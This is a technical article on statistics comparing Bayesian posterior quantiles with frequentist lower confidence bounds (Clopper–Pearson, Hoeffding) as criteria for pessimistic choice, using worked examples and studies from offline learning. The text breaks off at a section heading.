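# Bayesian posterior quantiles and frequentist lower confidence bounds as criteria for pessimistic decisions

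## What are the two ways to compute a pessimistic estimate?

A pessimistic decision rule picks the option with the highest cautious estimate of its value. The usual alternative, the greedy rule, picks the option with the highest estimated mean, without adjusting for uncertainty. There are two standard ways to compute the cautious estimate. A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over the unknown value, updates it on the data and takes a low quantile of the result. A frequentist uses no such distribution, but chooses a formula that rarely gives a number above the true value, whatever that value is. The two estimates are often close but have different guarantees.

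### Choosing once from a fixed dataset

The setting is a single choice from data already collected, with no chance to run more trials first. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a developer must choose the best of eight language models and five prompts on a test set of 30 items and justify the choice in a written report. Recommender systems raise the same problem, but the amount of data varies more between options. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2022) compares a restaurant that averages 5.0 over 5 reviews with one that averages 4.8 over 1,000. The greedy rule, which picks the highest average, chooses the first, although the second looks safer.

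Even when each option's estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the option the greedy rule selects can be too high on average, because errors in an option's favour make it more likely to be selected. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages about 0.85, so a decision maker who accepts it without adjustment will overestimate the selected option's value by that much on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and proposed Bayesian adjustment of the estimates as the remedy.

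A penalty that depends only on the number of observations can change the ranking of options only if some options have more observations than others. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Option 1 is worth 1, option 2 is worth 0, and each observation again has normal noise with a standard deviation of one. All but one of the observations are of option 1. The average for option 1 falls below 1 half the time, and the single observation of option 2 exceeds 1 with probability at least 0.15. When both happen, the greedy rule chooses option 2, so it loses at least 0.075 on average, however large the dataset is.

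To fix this, Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty of $\sqrt{2\ln(4K/\delta)/N_a}$ from each option's average, where $K$ is the number of options, $N_a$ is the number of observations of option $a$, and $\delta$ sets the confidence level. With $\delta = 0.05$, 1,000 observations of option 1 and one of option 2, the penalties are about 0.10 for option 1 and 3.19 for option 2. Option 2 is then chosen only if its one observation is above roughly 4, which happens in fewer than one dataset in 40,000.

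*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) shows the same pattern on a less artificial problem. It compares two policies learned offline, meaning from logged data alone. They share one fitted posterior and differ only in the final choice of action. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest posterior mean, while the penalised policy first subtracts 0.75 posterior standard deviations from each mean. One of the actions had little data behind it. At the smallest sample size, the greedy policy chose that action in 49% of test states and the penalised policy in 23%. At the largest, the figures were 2.0% and 0.1%. The average gain from the penalty shrank from 0.053 to 0.004, so on this benchmark at least, the penalty helped mostly when data were scarce.

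### The posterior quantile

Suppose option A succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and option B in 65 of 100. Assume that trials are independent and that each option has a fixed but unknown success rate $\theta$, which is also its value. The greedy rule picks A because its observed success rate is higher, 0.90 against 0.65. A pessimistic rule also needs a failure probability $\delta$, the accepted chance that its cautious estimate exceeds the true value. Here $\delta$ is 0.05.

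The Bayesian calculation begins with a prior, a distribution that gives how plausible each value of $\theta$ is before the data arrive. A uniform prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior at each $\theta$ by the probability of the observed data at that $\theta$, then rescales the result to total one, which gives the posterior. For $k$ successes in $n$ trials and a uniform prior, the posterior is the Beta($k+1$, $n-k+1$) distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this form for small tests of language models. The posterior is Beta(10, 2) for option A and Beta(66, 36) for option B.

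The posterior quantile at level $\delta$ is the value that the true quantity falls below with probability $\delta$, given the prior and the data. For option A, solving $11q^{10} - 10q^{11} = 0.05$ gives $q \approx 0.636$. For option B, a longer equation gives about 0.568. The pessimistic rule therefore picks A, as the greedy rule did.

A credible set is a set of parameter values that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. The range from 0.636 to 1 is a 95% credible set for option A, and its lower edge is the posterior quantile. These figures depend on the uniform prior. Another prior would move A's figure more than B's, because A has a tenth of the data.

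### The lower confidence bound

A frequentist treats $\theta$ as a fixed number and asks how a formula would perform over many datasets of the same kind. The coverage of a bound or set is the share of these datasets in which it is correct, for a fixed $\theta$. A lower confidence bound is a number computed from data that is at or below the true value in at least a share $1-\delta$ of repeated datasets, whatever the value of $\theta$. Good coverage at most values of $\theta$, or on average over them, is not enough.

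For success counts, the standard construction is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describes it as the inversion of a test: the bound excludes every rate that would make a result this good too improbable. In its one-sided form, the bound $L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more successes would have probability exactly $\delta$:

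$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}L^{j}(1-L)^{n-j}=\delta$$

For option A the equation reduces to $10L^9 - 9L^{10} = 0.05$, which gives $L \approx 0.606$. If the true success rate were any lower, the probability of 9 or more successes in 10 trials would be below 5%. For option B, $L \approx 0.564$, so choosing the option with the higher bound also selects A.

Thulin uses an identity that turns the sum into a quantile, which makes $L$ the $\delta$-quantile of Beta($k$, $n-k+1$). The uniform-prior posterior was Beta($k+1$, $n-k+1$), so the Bayesian and frequentist calculations differ here by one success. The Clopper–Pearson bound can also be read as a posterior quantile under an unusual prior concentrated near zero. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) points out that the matching upper bound needs a different prior.

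Much of the theory of pessimistic decisions uses a cruder tool, Hoeffding's inequality. For $n$ independent observations between 0 and 1, the probability that the observed mean exceeds the true mean by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting that expression equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the bound

$$L=\hat\theta-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the observed rate. Option A loses 0.387 and drops to 0.513. Option B loses only 0.122 and drops to 0.528. Now the pessimistic rule picks B.

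Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the outcomes. Outcomes between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, as *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (2024) notes, and the inequality always allows for that maximum, even though a success rate of 0.9 implies a variance of only 0.09. At a true success rate of 0.606, the chance of 9 or more successes in 10 trials is 5%, while Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that it is below 18%. But the bound holds for star ratings, test scores and any other outcome with known limits. Problems with a sequence of decisions need further allowances, which loosen the bound further.

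### What is random in each guarantee

Write $D$ for the dataset, $q(D)$ for the posterior quantile and $L(D)$ for the lower confidence bound. The two guarantees are then

$$P\big(\theta<q(D)\mid D\big)=\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(L(D)>\theta\mid\theta\big)\le\delta\ \text{ for every }\theta.$$

For a Bayesian posterior quantile, the dataset is fixed and the probability describes uncertainty about $\theta$, while for a frequentist lower confidence bound, $\theta$ is fixed and the probability describes how datasets vary. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026) make the same distinction in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* and call the frequentist guarantee a property that the procedure has before the experiment. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) prove both kinds of guarantee for lower bounds on the return of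 a decision policy. Their two theorems contain nearly the same inequality, but one conditions on the true model and the other on the dataset.

Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose an option's true success rate is 0.63 and many people each run ten trials of it. With a uniform prior, the posterior quantile is at least 0.636 after 9 or 10 successes, so it exceeds the true rate in 6.8% of datasets. The Clopper–Pearson bound exceeds it only after 10 successes, in 1.0% of datasets. The Hoeffding bound never exceeds it, since even 10 successes yield only 0.613. At this true rate, then, the posterior quantile is too high more often than the 5% that the frequentist guarantee allows.

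In the worst case, the posterior quantile is too high in every possible dataset. This happens if the true rate is 0.001, because even zero successes in ten trials gives a quantile of 0.0047. If the true rates were drawn from the uniform prior, however, the quantile would exceed them exactly 5% of the time, because a posterior quantile has its stated error rate when averaged over the prior.

Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound "exact" because it uses the exact binomial distribution. Its coverage is at least 95% and can be a good deal higher, as the failure rate of 1.0% shows.

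Conversely, the frequentist guarantee does not make it 95% probable that option A's success rate is above 0.606, because the theory does not assign such probabilities to $\theta$ after the data are in. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, quote Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory, making this point. They also give a deliberately silly procedure for estimating a mean from two observations, which reports the whole number line if the first observation is larger and an empty interval otherwise. It has 50% coverage, yet anyone who sees the output knows whether it contains the mean.

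The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that many people, including experienced researchers, misread confidence levels in this way. Sometimes the mistake makes little difference. Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, shows that the ordinary 95% confidence interval for a normal measurement is also approximately a 95% credible interval when the prior is nearly flat around the measurement.

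The literature's terminology adds to the confusion. Cief and colleagues use "lower confidence bound" (LCB) for both a Beta-posterior quantile and a Hoeffding bound. Their Bayesian formula also uses a lower-tail probability of $\delta/2$, while their Hoeffding formula uses $\delta$. This difference alone would lower option A's posterior quantile from 0.636 to 0.587. Arawjo calls some intervals "confidence intervals" while acknowledging that they are technically credible intervals.

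### Guarantee, inequality and failure probability

It is tempting to read the example as the Bayesian method choosing A and the frequentist method choosing B. But the Clopper–Pearson bound is as frequentist as Hoeffding's, and it chooses A. The disagreement at $\delta = 0.05$ comes from the looseness of one inequality. Changing $\delta$ removes it altogether:

| Failure probability | Posterior quantile, A / B | Clopper–Pearson, A / B | Hoeffding, A / B |
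|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.690 / 0.586 | 0.663 / 0.582 | 0.561 / 0.543 |
| 0.05 | 0.636 / 0.568 | 0.606 / 0.564 | 0.513 / 0.528 |
| 0.01 | 0.530 / 0.534 | 0.496 / 0.530 | 0.420 / 0.498 |

At 0.10 all three methods choose A, and at 0.01 all three choose B. If a paper reports that a posterior quantile did better than a Hoeffding bound, the difference may therefore come from the type of guarantee, the tightness of the inequality or, if the levels do not match, the choice of $\delta$.

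A tighter bound is useful only if its guarantee still holds. The textbook normal approximation subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the observed rate, which gives option A a bound of 0.744, far above any in the table. If the true rate were 0.74, this bound would exceed it in 22% of datasets of ten trials, against a nominal 5%. After ten successes in ten trials, the standard error is zero and the lower bound is 1. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals from this approximation covered the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 test items. Uniform-prior credible intervals did well in the same test, but the simulated true values came from a uniform distribution, which favors those intervals.

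The choice of $\delta$ is a decision about how cautious to be, and theorems about coverage don't determine it. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put the greedy and pessimistic rules in one family, which scores each option by its average plus $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the greedy rule, and a smaller $\delta$ corresponds to a more negative $\alpha$. The Hoeffding rule switches between options A and B at a $\delta$ of about 0.069. Practitioners often choose a penalty without mentioning $\delta$. For example, the penalty of 0.75 standard deviations in the Q-learning experiment corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.23 under a normal posterior.

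## How much does the prior matter, and when does it stop mattering?

Option A's posterior quantile of 0.636 rests on ten trials and a uniform prior, and with so few trials the prior supplies a large part of the number. A Beta($a$, $b$) prior works like extra data. After $k$ successes in $n$ trials it gives the posterior Beta($a+k$, $b+n-k$), so it counts as $a$ successes and $b$ failures on top of the real ones. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate:

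$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}=w\,\frac{a}{a+b}+(1-w)\,\frac{k}{n},\qquad w=\frac{a+b}{a+b+n}.$$

Suppose two people disagree about what to expect. One has watched most options of this kind fail and starts from Beta(2, 8), which has a mean of 0.2 and the weight of ten trials. The other is testing small variations on something that already works and starts from Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 0.9 and the weight of twenty trials. For option A, the sceptical prior makes up half of the posterior mean and the optimistic prior two thirds. For option B, with its 100 trials, the shares are 9% and 17%. The 5% posterior quantiles come out as follows:

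| Prior | Option with no trials | Option A (9 of 10) | Option B (65 of 100) | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 8) | 0.041 | 0.368 | 0.532 | B |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.050 | 0.636 | 0.568 | A |
| Optimistic, Beta(18, 2) | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.621 | A |

Switching between the sceptical and the optimistic prior moves option A's quantile by 0.43 and option B's by 0.09. This changes which option is chosen, although the data and the failure probability stay the same.

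The sceptical prior also changes the greedy rule's choice. The posterior means become 0.55 for A and 0.61 for B, so the rule chooses B even without subtracting a penalty. A low prior can therefore partly substitute for pessimism, and in some problems a suitable prior reproduces a pessimistic threshold exactly.

### An option without data

The first column of the table is the most worrying. Under the optimistic prior, an untried option scores 0.774 and beats option B, which has been tried 100 times.

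A normal model shows why. Let an option's value have the prior $N(\mu_0,\tau^2)$, and suppose $n$ observations with known noise variance $\sigma^2$ average $\bar x$. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a posterior density proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta-\mu_0)^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{n(\bar x-\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The exponent is quadratic in $\theta$, so the posterior is normal too. Collecting the terms in $\theta^2$ gives the posterior variance $v$, and collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives the posterior mean $m$:

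$$\frac1v=\frac1{\tau^2}+\frac n{\sigma^2},\qquad m=v\left(\frac{\mu_0}{\tau^2}+\frac{n\bar x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

At $\delta=0.05$ the posterior quantile is $m-1.645\sqrt v$. With $n=0$ it reduces to the prior's quantile, $\mu_0-1.645\tau$. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result for options described by many features. Off-policy learning means choosing a new policy from data that another policy logged, and with thousands of possible actions the log often has no data on some of them. If the prior treats actions as independent, the posterior of an unlogged action equals its prior.

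How much protection this gives depends on the numbers. With a prior mean of 0.5, a prior standard deviation of 0.2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, an option with 100 observations averaging 0.65 has a posterior quantile of 0.56, while an untried option's is 0.17. The untried option would need a prior mean above 0.89 to be chosen. This margin is comfortable, but it comes from the prior alone, and a higher prior mean or a smaller prior spread would remove it.

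Unlike a posterior quantile, a lower confidence bound for an option without data must be the lowest value the option could have, because any higher fixed number would be wrong in every dataset if the true value were below it. A frequentist pessimistic rule therefore never prefers an untried option to one whose bound is above the minimum. More data on other options do not remove this difference between the two criteria unless the prior or the model links the options.

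### How often the posterior quantile is too high

With ten trials and a true success rate of 0.75, the optimistic prior gives a quantile of about 0.71 after seven successes and 0.754 after eight. The bound therefore exceeds the true rate whenever there are eight or more successes, which happens in 53% of datasets. The nominal 95% bound is correct in only the other 47%.

The uniform prior does much better, giving a correct bound in 94% of datasets, about the same as its 93% at a true rate of 0.63. The sceptical prior's quantile never reaches 0.75, even after ten successes, so its coverage at that true rate is 100%. For a lower bound, a prior that sits above the true rate is the more serious mistake, because one that sits below it keeps the bound valid, though it causes good options to be rejected. But a prior is sceptical only relative to the true rate, and if that rate were 0.01, even this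 prior's quantile would be above it in every dataset.

The same thing happens in large scientific models. Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, trained a neural network to produce posteriors for the energy and direction of gamma rays. The training cases imitated rays from the Crab Nebula, and their distribution served as the prior. The nominal 90% credible sets contained the true values for 86% of simulated rays from that source, but for only 73% of simulated rays with the energies expected from dark matter, where high energies are more common. The sets for high-energy rays, which were rare in the training data, were shifted toward the more common lower energies. In another test, two different models of the Milky Way served as priors for the same star, and both produced nominal 90% sets with 0% actual coverage.

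Each gamma ray or star in these tests supplied only one observation. More observations per unknown quantity would have helped, as they do for a success rate. With the optimistic prior and a true rate of 0.75, the coverage of the 95% bound rises as follows:

| Trials | Coverage of the nominal 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 94% |

The prior shifts the posterior mean by about $3/n$ here, which is the prior's weight of 20 trials times its error of 0.15, divided by $n$. The standard error is about $0.43/\sqrt n$, so the shift is about $6.9/\sqrt n$ standard errors. This goes to zero slowly, and after a thousand trials the shift is still about 0.2 standard errors.

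### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

The general version of this result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Let $\hat\theta$ be the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the parameter value that makes the data most probable, and let $\theta_0$ be the true value. The Fisher information $I(\theta_0)$ measures how much one observation reveals about the parameter. For a success rate it is $1/(\theta_0(1-\theta_0))$. Under the theorem's conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate:

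$$\theta\mid D\;\approx\;N\!\left(\hat\theta,\ \frac{1}{nI(\theta_0)}\right).$$

The prior no longer affects this approximation. Across repeated datasets, $\hat\theta$ is approximately normal around $\theta_0$ with the same variance as the posterior. The 5% posterior quantile is about $\hat\theta-1.645/\sqrt{nI(\theta_0)}$, so it exceeds $\theta_0$ only when $\hat\theta$ is more than 1.645 standard errors above $\theta_0$. That happens in about 5% of datasets, which makes the quantile an approximate 95% lower confidence bound. *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) notes that a good approximation to the posterior is therefore a practical way to construct confidence sets.

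For posterior quantiles and confidence bounds to converge, the model has to contain the true distribution and depend smoothly on a fixed number of parameters, and the data have to identify those parameters. The prior also needs positive density around the true values. If it rules out success rates above 0.7 and the true rate is 0.75, no amount of data will move the posterior to the true rate. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) illustrates the convergence with a Beta(2, 2) prior on a success rate, and warns that gaps in coverage can persist in finite samples, particularly with an informative prior or a wrong model.

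### Priors chosen to match frequentist coverage

One can choose a prior to make posterior quantiles agree closely with frequentist coverage. *Objective Priors* (2011) defines a first-order probability-matching prior as one whose posterior quantiles have the stated coverage up to an error of order $1/n$. Any positive continuous prior achieves an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, according to *The Choice of Noninformative Priors for Thompson Sampling in Multiparameter Bandit Models* (2023). With $n = 10{,}000$ observations, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01 and $1/n$ is 0.0001, although the actual errors also depend on the constants multiplying these terms.

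With a single parameter, Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$, is the only prior that matches to first order. *Bayesian Discrepancy Measure* (2025) credits this result to Welch and Peers. For the mean of normal data with known variance, Jeffreys' prior is flat and the match is exact at every sample size. For a success rate, it is Beta(½, ½), which places more density near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior.

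A matching prior can be less cautious than a uniform one. Jeffreys' prior gives option A a quantile of 0.669, compared with 0.636 under the uniform prior. It can also match poorly in small samples. If the true rate is 0.65, its quantile is too high after nine or ten successes in ten trials, which happens in 8.6% of datasets. This mismatch arises because success counts are whole numbers, while the theory uses smooth expansions that ignore the jumps between them. For an untried option, Jeffreys' prior gives a quantile of only 0.006, which is almost as strict as a confidence bound.

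Most real models also have nuisance parameters, which affect the data but are not the quantity of interest. If the question is a restaurant's average star rating, the rest of the distribution of ratings is a nuisance. Matching priors exist for some of these problems. For example, the prior proportional to $1/\sigma$ matches to second order for normal data with unknown mean and standard deviation $\sigma$. With many parameters, *The Choice of Noninformative Priors* describes matching priors as hard to derive, and the right prior can change with the quantity of interest. The bigger drawback is that a matching prior discards whatever the decision maker knew beforehand, when using that knowledge was the main reason to be Bayesian.

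### Where more data do not help

The prior still matters in a large dataset if the number of unknowns grows with the number of observations. Suppose a million options each have one observation with noise of standard deviation one, and each true value has a standard normal prior. An option with observation $x$ has the posterior $N(x/2,\,1/2)$ and a 5% quantile of $x/2-1.16$. This quantile exceeds the true value in 1% of datasets if the true value is 0, and in 37% if it is −2. Adding another million options would change neither figure, because each option would still have only one observation.

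The failure rate is still 5% on average over the prior, as for any 5% posterior quantile, but the failures fall almost entirely on options that are worse than the prior mean, where a pessimistic rule is most needed. *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) proves a related result for regression with many weak effects. Credible intervals have the right average coverage if the prior matches the true distribution of the effects. Under a different prior, coverage depends on the mismatch, and collecting data at that scale does not remove this dependence.

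A wrong model is a different problem from a wrong prior, because the posterior can concentrate around the true rate and still have the wrong width. Suppose the 100 trials of an option come from 20 users who try it five times each, and each user gets the same result every time. The binomial model assumes 100 independent results, but the data contain only 20. If the true rate is 0.65, the uniform-prior quantile exceeds it in 25% of datasets. With more users of the same kind, this failure rate levels off at 23%.

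Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem for this case explains the pattern. The posterior's limiting variance is $V^{-1}$, where $V$ is the curvature of the assumed log-likelihood. The estimate's actual variance across datasets is $V^{-1}DV^{-1}$, where $D$ is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope. When the model is correct, $D=V$ and the two variances agree. In the example with repeated users, $D=5V$, so the posterior's variance is five times too small. *Variational bagging* (2025) concludes more generally that credible sets from a misspecified model should not be expected to have valid coverage, even in the limit. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) points out that the error can be arbitrarily large. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) shows that credible sets can be too wide, which is the safe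 direction, or too narrow, depending on the true distribution.

This doesn't in itself favor lower confidence bounds, because the Clopper–Pearson bound also assumes 100 independent trials and fails in the same 25% of datasets. Hoeffding's bound fails in only 12%, but only because it is looser. A guarantee that holds "whatever the truth" covers every value of $\theta$ within the assumed sampling model, but not errors in the model itself.

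One repair is to raise the likelihood to a power below one, called the learning rate, which widens the posterior. A power of 1/5 would fix the example with repeated users. But the analyst has to estimate the right power from data, and a single power cannot correct the variances of several parameters when they are wrong by different factors.

### Direct comparisons in pessimistic learning

Few experiments compare Bayesian and frequentist bounds within the same pessimistic rule. Cief and colleagues did so for ranking search results. They took the ten most frequent queries in a Yandex search log and fitted click models, which describe how users scan a list and decide what to click. They treated the fitted models as the truth. In each run, they drew 1,000 records, generated new clicks, estimated every item's appeal and chose the list with the highest pessimistic value. They repeated this 500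 times for each setting and measured how far the chosen list's value fell below that of the best list.

The frequentist version used Hoeffding's inequality. The Bayesian version used either a uniform prior or a prior fitted by empirical Bayes, which picks the prior that makes the observed clicks across all items most probable. Both versions beat the greedy rule at most values of $\delta$, and the Bayesian version beat the frequentist one in most experiments. The Bayesian version also did better in a harder test, which took the simulated truth from the first 23 days of logs and the learning data from the remaining four. In that test, the frequentist bound did poorly under two of the three click models.

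This win shows mainly that Hoeffding's inequality is a poor tool for rare clicks. It would be a mistake to credit the Bayesian guarantee, because the experiment did not include a tighter frequentist bound such as Clopper–Pearson. The fitted prior for an item's appeal was Beta(1, 8), which has a mean of one in nine. At that click rate and $\delta=0.2$, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts about 2.2 times as much as a normal approximation to the Bayesian bound, even after allowing for the smaller tail probability in the Bayesian formula. An item with an average click rate needs about 65 views before its Hoeffding bound rises above zero.

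The fitted prior usually did better than the uniform prior, but the significant gains came mostly at $\delta=1$, where the Bayesian bound is the posterior median and contains no pessimism. This fits the example of options A and B, where a sceptical prior changed the greedy rule's choice. If the prior already lowers the estimates for rarely seen items, the penalty has less effect.

Cief and colleagues also tested pessimistic bounds that assumed the wrong click model. When the bounds assumed a model with several clicks per list, but the clicks came from a model that multiplies position and appeal, the bounds did worse than a method that reweights the logged outcomes without any click model. When the two models were swapped, the bounds did better. So a misspecified model can cancel the advantage of pessimism, but does not always.

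The mathematics of Aouali and colleagues isolates the price of a prior more cleanly than these experiments do, because both of their intervals surround the same estimate. For an action described by $d$ features, the Bayesian interval extends $\alpha$ posterior standard deviations to each side, where

$$\alpha=\sqrt{d+2\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}+2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The frequentist interval has to hold for any fixed truth, so it needs $\alpha$ plus a second term for a prior centred in the wrong place. In one dimension the normal model shows where this term comes from. The posterior mean is pulled toward the prior mean by $(v/\tau^2)(\mu_0-\theta)$. Dividing by the posterior standard deviation $\sqrt v$ gives

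$$\frac{\sqrt v\,|\mu_0-\theta|}{\tau^2}\;\le\;\frac{|\mu_0-\theta|}{\tau},$$

because the posterior is never wider than the prior. The extra term is thus at most the distance between the prior mean and the truth, measured in prior standard deviations. With ten features and $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ is about 5.2. If the truth may lie three prior standard deviations away, the multiplier rises to 8.2.

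A confident prior therefore shortens the Bayesian interval but lengthens the frequentist one if the truth might be far from the prior. The frequentist interval also requires assuming an upper limit on that distance. However, the published term is a worst case. In the one-dimensional formula, the actual pull toward the prior shrinks as data reduce $v$, while the upper limit stays the same.

Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, avoid the choice by relying on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of rules that picks a patient's next treatment from the history so far. Their method fits a Bayesian model with parameters $w$ and builds a credible set for $w$, say at the 95% level. The cautious value of each treatment is the lowest value that any $w$ in the set assigns to it. They prove that, as the data grow,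 these values lie below the true ones for all patients and treatments at once with probability at least 95%. Taking the lowest value over a credible set of transition probabilities is also common in problems with long sequences of decisions.

The simulations compared Zhou and colleagues' Bayesian method with a greedy one and with an earlier pessimistic method by Jin, Yang and Wang, whose penalty contains a constant that the user must choose. Datasets ranged from 500 to 3,000 patients. When some treatments were rare in the log, both pessimistic methods beat the greedy one. When the log covered all treatments well, the earlier method's penalty was too large and raised its regret in the single-stage problems, while the Bayesian method did about as well as the greedy one. Zhou and colleagues also used intensive-care records to choose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, with an organ-failure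 score as the outcome. Their method had the highest estimated average reward of the three, but this estimate came from reweighted historical records, and nobody treated patients according to the new policy.

In practice, a confidence level is easier to set than an arbitrary constant. But the guarantee is weaker than it looks, especially for the neural networks used on the hospital data. The theorem requires parameters that the data can identify. Swapping two hidden units in an ordinary neural network changes the weights but not the predictions, so the data cannot identify the weights. Zhou and colleagues leave misspecified models and approximation errors to future work.

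The method also only approximates the minimum. It draws random values of $w$ from an approximate posterior, keeps those inside the credible set and uses the lowest value that any of them gives. If the value is linear in 100 parameters, the true minimum over a 95% credible set lies about 11 posterior standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of 10,000 random draws typically lies only about four below it. The proof avoids this problem by letting the number of draws go to infinity. The smaller penalty may well lead to better choices in practice, since 11 standard deviations is a lot, but the theorem doesn't justify those choices.

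### Remedies and their costs

The most natural remedy is to learn the prior from related cases. If a company has tested 200 earlier options, their success rates indicate what a new one is likely to achieve. Empirical Bayes does this for the items in a ranking, and a hierarchical model does it by assuming that all options share an unknown cause. Aouali and colleagues use such a model, so observations of one film also inform the estimates for similar films, and even an action that was never logged gets an updated prior. In their simulations with 1,000 logged records, the advantage over independent priors grew as the number of actions rose from 10 to 100,000. The model also did better on film ratings, where they had to learn the shared structure by clustering films into five groups. However, they combined the model with a greedy policy, so the results support its estimates but provide little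 evidence about the coverage of cautious bounds.

Learning a prior from old options requires assuming that the new option resembles them. A prior learned from 200 minor variations will be narrow and wrong for an option of a new kind, and the new option has no data of its own to correct it. Empirical Bayes also usually treats the fitted prior as known, which makes the bounds too tight when there are few related cases. Aouali and colleagues name the assumption of a well-specified prior as the main limitation of their work.

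Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the single prior with a set of priors. For a pessimistic rule, the obvious score for an option is the lowest posterior quantile that any prior in the set produces. Suppose the set contains every Beta prior worth at most ten trials. The most pessimistic prior is equivalent to ten failures and no successes, and it gives scores of 0.27 for option A and 0.51 for option B. The rule chooses B, and anyone whose prior is in the set can accept both scores as valid, though cautious, bounds. An untried option scores zero, as it would with a confidence bound.

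The result depends heavily on the limit of ten trials. Without a limit, every dataset is outweighed by some prior in the set, so every option scores zero and the rule gives no way to choose between them. Ritmeester (2026), in *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals*, objects on practical grounds that stating a set of priors and computing with it is generally no easier than working with one prior.

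Ritmeester's own proposal, in a version dated November 13, 2026, needs a prior only for the quantity of interest. It reduces the data to a summary whose distribution is known, or can be bounded, for each value of that quantity, then applies Bayes' theorem to the summary alone. For the share of users who give a restaurant at least four stars, the summary is the number who did so, which has a binomial distribution whatever the other ratings look like. Someone who sees only the resulting 95% interval should assign 95% probability to the true share lying within it, but inspecting the full dataset may give them reason to assign a different probability.

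For an average rather than a share, the procedure adds random noise to the sample mean and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the distribution of the result. With plenty of data, the resulting 95% interval is about 49% wider than the ordinary Hoeffding interval and at least twice as wide as a standard Bayesian one. With small samples, it can be narrower than the Hoeffding interval because it uses the prior on the mean.

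The proposal solves only part of the problem for pessimistic choice. Options A and B have no nuisance parameters, so their quantiles would be just as sensitive to the prior. The proposal would help with ratings, costs or test scores, where a full prior over all possible distributions is hard to write down. Its guarantee applies to someone who has seen only the reported interval, so it does not cover an agent that stores and examines its complete log.

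Carzon and colleagues take a more frequentist route and correct the posterior after computing it. They use calibration cases with known parameters to learn, for each possible parameter value, how low the posterior density at that value tends to fall when it is the true one. The corrected 90% set keeps every value whose density is above the 10th percentile of the densities expected if that value were true. In the tests on gamma rays and stars, this restored coverage to about 90% across the parameter range. After the correction, the prior affects the size of the set but not its validity. If the prior is right, the corrected sets are the smallest on average among all sets with valid coverage, and if it is wrong, they are larger.

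This remedy needs many calibration cases, spread over all plausible parameter values and generated by the same process as the new data. In physics, an accurate simulator can supply them. A company that wants to try something unlike anything in its records usually has no such cases.

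## Why are worst-case bounds often so wide?

A cautious bound can be far below the true value for several reasons, only some of which reflect a lack of data. One reason is that the bound uses a loose inequality. For option A (9 successes in 10 trials), Hoeffding's inequality gave a bound well below the Clopper–Pearson bound.

Bounds also get wider when they must hold for many options at once. Suppose a developer computes a separate 95% bound for each of 40 equally good options and picks the option with the highest bound. If the data are independent and each bound fails in exactly 5% of datasets, the winning bound is too high in $1-0.95^{40}$, or 87%, of them. The usual correction uses the union bound, which limits the probability that at least one of several events happens to at most the sum of their probabilities. If the developer gives each option a failure probability of 0.05/40, all 40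 bounds hold in at least 95% of datasets. For option A, this lowers the Clopper–Pearson bound from 0.606 to 0.386 and the Hoeffding bound from 0.513 to 0.322.

Bounds are also wider for plans with many steps. The value of such a plan depends on many unknown probabilities, and the usual method is to take the worst case over a single set of plausible models. That set is large because the bounds must hold for every possible plan at once, including plans nobody will follow.

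### Planning against a set of models

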